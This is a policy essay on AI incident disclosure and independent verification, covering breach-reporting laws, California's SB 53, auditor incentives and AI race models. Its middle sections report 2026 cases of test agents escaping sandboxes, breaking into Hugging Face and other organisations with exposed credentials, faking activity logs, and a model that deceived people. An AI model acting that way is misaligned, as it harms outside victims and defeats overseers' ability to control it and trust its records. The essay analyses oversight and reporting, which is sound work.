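California's data-breach law, which took effect in 2003, made companies tell people when thieves might have taken certain personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. No other state required such a notice. After officials elsewhere protested, ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more people nationwide. This is strong evidence that a duty to report can produce reports that a company would not have volunteered.

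In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used differences in when states adopted data breach disclosure laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A 2008 draft with fewer years of data had found no statistically significant effect. They relied on consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. The study doesn't show whether companies searched harder for breaches or less hard, because nobody can count the breaches that companies never noticed.

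Some companies have hidden breaches they knew about. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and kept quiet for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The threat of prosecution may deter managers from hiding breaches more than a fine that shareholders pay.

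Most of the laws excuse a company from reporting if the stolen data were encrypted, which gives companies a reason to encrypt. But in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals with encryption software did not have fewer publicised data losses. They suspected that the software had made hospitals less careful about their own staff and equipment.

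### Deciding what counts as an incident

The SEC requires a listed company to report a material cyber incident within four business days and to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The four days begin when the company itself decides that the incident is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. After the rule took effect in December 2023, several companies used the new filing for incidents that they had not yet assessed or said were not material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading so that investors could tell which ones were material.

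An incident's materiality to investors is also a poor guide to its danger to everyone else. If a large listed developer's model breaks into a small business's computers, the business may suffer badly without any visible effect on the developer's profits.

Congress tried a broader duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It gives companies in sectors such as energy and water 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It protects companies that report by barring the government from bringing an enforcement case based solely on a report, and by exempting reports from freedom-of-information law. The government can subpoena a company that doesn't report, and may use what it learns from the subpoena against the company.

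The duty cannot start until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines which incidents and companies it covers. The agency's April 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations and brought in an estimated 210,000 reports over roughly a decade, at a cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. Many companies objected that the draft was too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, four years after the law passed.

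| System | What must be reported | Deadline | Who reads it | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Nothing, but any safety problem is welcome | 10 days, to earn protection | NASA; the public, without names | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes |
| Nuclear regulator | Listed events, with or without harm | 1 to 8 hours if urgent; 60 days for a written report | Mostly public | Lighter treatment for some problems that operators find themselves |
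| State breach laws | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies by state | Victims, often state officials | Usually none needed if the data were encrypted |
| SEC rule | Cyber incidents material to investors | 4 business days after that decision | Everyone | Delay possible for national security or public safety |
| 2022 infrastructure law | Serious cyber incidents, as the agency defines them | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Federal agencies | Report alone cannot support an enforcement case |
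| SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State office | Exempt from public-records law |

SB 53 offers confidentiality, but it does not protect a developer from state punishment for what its report reveals. The Attorney General may also pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government.

### Who revealed what in 2026

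In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within weeks, several more cases became public.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a different test | OpenAI |
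| 21 July | OpenAI's models had caused the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI |
| 28 July | OpenAI's models had also got into a few accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic |
| 5 August | A Meta model had broken into another company | Meta |
| 26 August | Technical reports on the Hugging Face breach, including earlier warning signs | OpenAI and outside evaluators |
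| 4 September | OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki in May and June | Outside researchers |
| By 10 September | Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January | Anthropic |
| Late September | Incidents had involved an Australian Medicare site and US government websites | Press reports |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. A week after that, OpenAI (2026) added that it had found a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, none as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

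Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement. It started on 23 July, looked at 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations involved before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, the public might never have heard about these incidents.

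The search was quick because Anthropic already had the transcripts, but it was incomplete. In August the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts it had missed. Muncaster (2026) reported it on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity. A company's statement that it found no incidents is weak evidence unless readers know how thoroughly it searched.

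Meta's disclosure came six days after Anthropic's first one. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) linked it to growing concern about how developers contain their models. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Anthropic had already said that its own incidents involved its partner Irregular's test environments and that Irregular was investigating. Meta may therefore have expected its case to come out anyway, although it has not given this as a reason for disclosing it.

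Outside researchers discovered more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had left on a German programming wiki, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. OpenAI had not announced the incident, and nobody had detected the edits until late August. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) also relied on two people familiar with the matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

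### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", reproduced by AGORA, has four parts. An event has to fit one of them:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
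- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the fourth could apply to what happened at Hugging Face. The first and third require someone to have been hurt, and nobody is known to have been. The second requires a catastrophe to have happened, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

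In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through the act's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, but noted that the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the act's evaluation exception covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to bring out deception. Their reading fits the act's wording better, since "this behavior" in the exception refers to deceiving the developer.

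They considered the last condition the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk somewhat. But the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. A real event like this may also be better evidence of risk than any test.

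Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the act, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the act was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. It is unclear from either statement which condition the hack failed to meet.

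Later in August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That made the deception condition easier to meet than it had seemed at the hearing, although it was still unclear whether catastrophic risk had increased. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach.

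If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. The company says it connected the breach to its own models on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The report could have been very short, because the act requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for submitting reports, says that reports will be kept confidential.

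A wider definition of a critical safety incident would have mattered more than a shorter deadline. In late May, OpenAI staff first noticed models reaching the open internet. If the act had covered any escape from a test environment, a report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, but OpenAI's managers would at least have had to decide what to tell it. New York and Illinois will give developers only 72 hours to report, but Arnold and Llerena point out that both states define a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

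The definition also requires a developer to know too much too soon. A company may need to investigate for weeks to tell whether a model deceived it or whether the event shows increased risk, and outside experts may need the report to judge for themselves. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the company has contained the problem. They also warn about duties that apply only if a company assesses risk, because without a minimum standard for assessments, the company can avoid those duties by assessing less. SB 53's duty to summarize assessments of internal-use risk has this weakness.

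### OpenAI's account of the delays, and its critics'

OpenAI says it did not know earlier that its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the company's chronology. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the announced attack without realising that its own models had carried it out. On 19 July, it discovered that the models had escaped and began cancelling the credentials they had obtained. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel more credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It told the public on 21 July.

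Tom's Hardware instead counts ten days from the weekend of the attack until OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were behind it. Both counts can be right, because the ten days include the time OpenAI took to understand what had happened on its network. Critics think it should have worked this out much sooner.

The August reports gave them better evidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reach the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But staff had noticed both signals at the time, so OpenAI already had some of the information it needed and did not act on it.

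OpenAI also needed time to explain the breach in detail. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were calling for more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date. The report came about a month later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed matters that the company had still not disclosed. METR and Redwood had agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in May. They had also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it responded. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

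*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, makes the harshest case. The three, whose experience includes working in a frontier lab and helping AI whistleblowers, say that OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach only after the victim had announced it, kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responding to complaints about the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

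The German wiki is harder for OpenAI to explain than the five days in July. It was reasonable for the company to check the facts before naming itself as the attacker, but if it knew about the wiki for weeks, it could have told the owner and the public before finishing its investigation. The available evidence does not show exactly when OpenAI learned of the wiki.

Rushing a disclosure informs readers sooner, but it can also mislead them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because its models had said they believed they were in a simulation. For some weeks, readers had a more reassuring account than the evidence supported. After a longer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It says its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

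### What made companies speak up

The sequence of events gives some support to voluntary disclosure. Anthropic revealed attacks that two of the victims had not noticed, even though California's law probably did not require it to tell anyone. OpenAI's admission had prompted the search that found those attacks, and made it less embarrassing for the next company to come forward.

But the same events show how little anyone had looked beforehand. Anthropic's transcripts had contained evidence of break-ins since January, and once it searched for them, it found three of the four within a day. It had a strong reason to find such failures and no rule against looking, but apparently nothing prompted it to look until a rival's failure became public.

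Outsiders also had a lot of influence. Hugging Face announced the first breach, and independent researchers found the wiki. In the earlier calculation, searching is worthwhile when outsiders are likely to discover an incident, even if reporting it would do the developer a lot of harm. Discovery was likely at Hugging Face, where a competent security team was watching, and much less likely at the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Whether a developer searches for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover depends much more on its conscience or on rules.

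The legal action that followed the disclosures could discourage future ones. California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, CalMatters reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI could not have avoided this by staying silent, since Hugging Face had already called the police. But a company whose victims have noticed nothing may search less for incidents if it expects its report to bring a lawsuit and has no protection like the one the FAA offers pilots. Protecting it from every lawsuit would go too far, because the victims would then have no remedy. Even the FAA's protection does not cover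 accidents.

None of this shows whether mandatory reporting would have brought more reports or fewer, because the state decided its duty did not apply. SB 53's high threshold probably did not stop anyone from searching in 2026, because they would have had to report almost nothing they found. For the same reason, the law did not lead to a report of the breach that prompted the hearing.

No one can calculate what share of incidents developers have disclosed. Soon after OpenAI's announcement in July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had revealed nothing similar, and warned that this did not mean nothing had happened. Meta disclosed its own case about two weeks later. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due from January 2027, may not show whether the others had incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing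 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A summary with no incidents would look the same whether developers had none, had none that qualified, or had not looked.

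## Who checks that disclosures are true, and what do the checkers stand to gain?

California's annual summary of incidents would be more credible if somebody independent had searched the developers' records. The theory of unravelling assumes that nobody can lie, but dishonest developers can make the same claims as honest ones. Suppose half of all models have adequate safeguards, and every developer of such a model says so. If four in five of the other developers make the same claim, each claim has a 56% chance of being true, hardly better than the 50% a reader would have assumed without it. If inspectors exposed three-quarters of the false claims, each remaining claim would have an 83% chance of being true.

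Hiring a checker helps only if the checker gains more from accuracy than from pleasing the client. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report has a 60% chance of ending the contract, so its expected cost to the auditor is $3 million. A falsely favourable report would cost the auditor $20 million in fines and lost reputation if discovered, but with a 10% chance of discovery its expected cost is only $2 million, so the auditor does better by being lenient. If the chance of discovery doubles, that expected cost rises to $4 million and the auditor does better by being honest.

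An auditor can be lenient without lying, by choosing an easy test, accepting a doubtful explanation or agreeing to leave an awkward subject out of the review.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater.

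The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

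Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
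- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

At the other plants, still under the old system, auditors reported that 93% were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. They put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit. Engineers who back-checked the readings found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

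The four changes together made a false report of compliance about 80% less likely. Going by the study's averages, roughly one in three passing results was false under the old system, and about one in twelve under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

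The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group inflate this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it used such penalties against about one plant in ten, cutting off their power or water. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

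The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator adopted part of the package, requiring random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

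### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

Richer countries have had the same problem with much larger audit firms. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The act also limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

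Credit-rating agencies mostly earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

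Concern for its reputation can counter an auditor's incentive to please clients. Where there are only a few large audit firms, each has a valuable name to protect, although recent American history suggests that this isn't enough without oversight. Frontier AI also has few clients, and an auditor with five may not survive losing two, so it has more reason to keep each one happy than a firm with hundreds.

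### Who tests frontier models

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has the longest public record of any outside organisation. Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office fund it. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, but it avoids most of the financial conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

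METR still needs companies' permission to do much of its work, including testing closed models before their release and studying how companies use AI internally. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR can test without permission because anybody can download their weights.

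Developers have recently given METR more access. METR has published tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists what Anthropic provided, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, and METR tried to mark where its own conclusions did too.

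This is more than a reader of a system card gets, but the evidence still came from the company under review. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith. It thought its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it did not claim to have audited anything.

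Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals. Like METR, it has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published some of its findings in their system cards. Private security companies such as Irregular also run tests for developers.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its work is meant to build trust and "support confident adoption" of AI.

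Taxpayers fund government testing institutes, so a developer can't threaten their income. But a government that wants people to adopt AI, or wants AI companies to invest in its country, may not welcome an alarming report from its own testers. An institute that depends on companies to grant access voluntarily also has reason to stay on good terms with them.

### The price of bad news

An evaluator that publishes bad news risks losing access to the next model. The developer can limit access without announcing a ban, by sending the model only a week before release, offering a weaker version or inviting another evaluator. METR complained in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3. Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for a developer one day. The developers' own researchers can get into trouble for talking to evaluators, as OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 suggest.

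Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had required the right to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that its other published reports had not required such approval. An agreed scope can restrict evaluators just as much, as it did in METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

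Developers do sometimes publish bad news about their own models. In 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived people so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card and explained that it had since corrected a fault in training. Publishing a problem it had already fixed brought Anthropic some embarrassing headlines but did not delay the release. A developer would find it harder to publish the same advice about a finished model just before its release.

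Evaluators can also have the opposite bias. Many donors to AI safety groups worry about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator that kept finding no serious risks might struggle to raise money. This makes it important for evaluators to publish their methods and reassuring results along with their warnings.

### Trust, but who verifies?

SB 53 is supposed to deal with false claims through "trust but verify", which Ziosi and colleagues see as a way to combine flexibility with independent accountability. In their account, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because developers have most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

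So far, California has built much more of the first part than the second. Neither its Office of Emergency Services nor its Attorney General has inspectors inside the companies, and a developer can meet its duty to describe outside assessments by saying it uses them very little. Ziosi and coauthors accept that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and call the act a first step.

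Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that because the act lacks a robust duty of outside verification, the state may enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group quotes Bommasani and colleagues, who warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies had misled the public despite the available evidence.

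Shen and colleagues call this kind of problem an "enforcement gap" between what a law makes companies disclose and what anybody does to ensure that the disclosures are accurate. It is one of three fallacies they find in laws on AI training data. A government has to check that a company has published something and that the contents are true, and the second check is much harder. From 1998 to 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading food labels, although it employs many scientists and food is far easier to test than an AI model.

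Some argue that a disclosure law needs an agency that is clearly responsible for enforcing it and has enough resources to do so, along with penalties in proportion to the violation. AB 2013, California's training-data law, names no agency to enforce it. SB 53 names the Attorney General, but its fines are small for the largest developers.

Even a well-funded agency can't verify everything from outside. A model may have learned from a book that it never reproduces, so questioning the model can't prove that the developer left the book out. Safety claims are also hard to check, because an outsider can repeat a test on the released model but not on the version that the company tested two months earlier with the safeguards switched off. Shen and colleagues advise legislators not to demand disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them.

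Competitors can do some of the checking. US law lets a company sue a rival over deceptive claims, and the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, accusing it of misleading buyers about how much pomegranate juice one of its drinks contained. AI developers have the skill to test each other's released models and would gain customers by exposing a false claim. But each may hesitate to challenge a rival because doing so could invite the same scrutiny, and none can inspect a rival's internal models.

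Illinois's annual audits will only partly solve the problem, because the developer will hire the auditor. Although the fee can't depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract will still have a reason to please the developer, as Gujarat's auditors did. The audits also give companies another reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes the same objection to New York's law.

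### The developers' case for limits

Developers want to control when and how outside testing happens, but they don't generally oppose it. *Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to a company's own work.

The strongest argument against outside testing concerns security. An evaluator who can use an unreleased model without its safeguards is one more target for thieves and spies, and may be easier to break into than the developer. Detailed results of a biological-weapons test could help somebody build such a weapon. Outside testing can also cause accidents. The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 involved test environments run by an outside company, Irregular.

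Evaluators could also leak trade secrets. An evaluator learns a model's release date, its abilities and sometimes how it was trained, and may be working for a rival the following month. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some precautions, which reduce the risk of a leak but cannot eliminate it. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a code name.

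An evaluator with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability, but may also raise a false alarm, which hurts the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, deep but secure access to non-public information so they can verify developers' claims. An auditor could, for example, examine sensitive material on the company's premises and publish only conclusions. Security justifies rules on where auditors work and what they may copy. It is a much weaker reason for letting a company choose its auditor or edit the findings, and a developer could cite security to hide an embarrassing result. Someone other than the developer should therefore be able to judge whether each redaction is necessary.

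### Three ways to make honesty pay

Reformers have proposed three main remedies, and each removes a different reason for leniency.

| Remedy | What the checker no longer has to fear | Who could still apply pressure | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The developer hiring somebody more lenient | The government, or a future employer | The auditor may lack skill, time or access |
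| A pooled fund pays | Losing income from one developer | Whoever runs the fund | The developer can still refuse access |
| Legal protection for evaluators | Lawsuits and closed accounts | Donors and employers | Nobody has to show them unreleased models |

Having a regulator assign auditors is closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would stop developers from choosing their own auditors, but few auditors are qualified to assess frontier AI, and each would need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The government could also do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, this might be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry from nothing.

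The same commentary shows how a weak design could undermine the incentive. It examines a proposal for CAISI to test every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. A developer expecting a bad result would then gain by cooperating slowly. Pausing the countdown whenever a developer was late with information would remove that advantage.

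A pooled fund would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. If five developers contributed equally, an angry developer that withdrew would cut the fund by a fifth, but it could cancel a direct contract entirely. The contributors share an interest in avoiding tests that embarrass them all, so the industry should not choose who receives the money. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework supports pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

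Legal protection helps a different group, the researchers who test released models without an invitation. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so a researcher who finds a flaw may lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter. A safe harbour would protect anyone who tested in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. It costs governments little and makes outsiders more likely to catch a false claim about a released model, though it would not help with internal models.

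METR already refuses the companies' money, so a legal right of access would help it more than a change in who pays. Gujarat's auditors had something close to that right, because the law required factories to have an audit. An AI law could similarly give assigned auditors a right of access to specified records, models and staff, and let the developer dispute only the security arrangements.

None of the three remedies includes back-checks. A regulator could add them by having a second team repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, if the developer had to keep that version. The auditor would not know in advance which tests would be repeated, so it would have a reason to do all of them properly.

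## Does knowing more about rivals slow an AI race or speed it up?

An auditor's report on one developer also reaches its rivals. If the report shows that the developer tests its models properly and isn't far ahead, a rival may decide it can take more time over its own models. But the rival may also conclude that it could take the lead by hurrying, and may learn a useful technique from the report. Researchers have argued for both effects. Which is stronger depends on what the developer discloses and on how much a small lead is worth.

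### A race in which ignorance is safest

The case against openness draws heavily on a short mathematical model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

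Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team gets (1 − e)s by losing and about s − 0.3 by just overtaking. The second team does better by overtaking when es is greater than 0.3, so to stay in front the leader must choose a safety level of 0.3/e or less. At e = 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90%.

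Teams that know only their own capability cannot react to a close rival. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team always wins, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak.

If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, which is µ divided by the product of e and the number of teams, again capped at 1. When µ is large, two teams' capabilities usually differ by a lot, so a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins.

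The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, but making capabilities public is not always worse than letting each team know only its own. In the last row, skill matters little compared with cutting corners, and the teams care less about losing. All the teams are then weak, so those that know only their own capability take large risks. A leader that can also see its rival's capability knows how cautious it can be without losing its lead.

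### Races that luck can decide

The highest score always wins in that model, so even a tiny advantage can be worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a number m, called decisiveness, to set how much a lead improves a country's chance of winning. If one country's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and almost always when m is 60.

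Public information has two opposing effects. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader, but countries that discover they are close cut safety drastically. When m is low, close countries gain less from cutting corners, so the calming effect outweighs the danger. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, which assumes strong enmity, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that.

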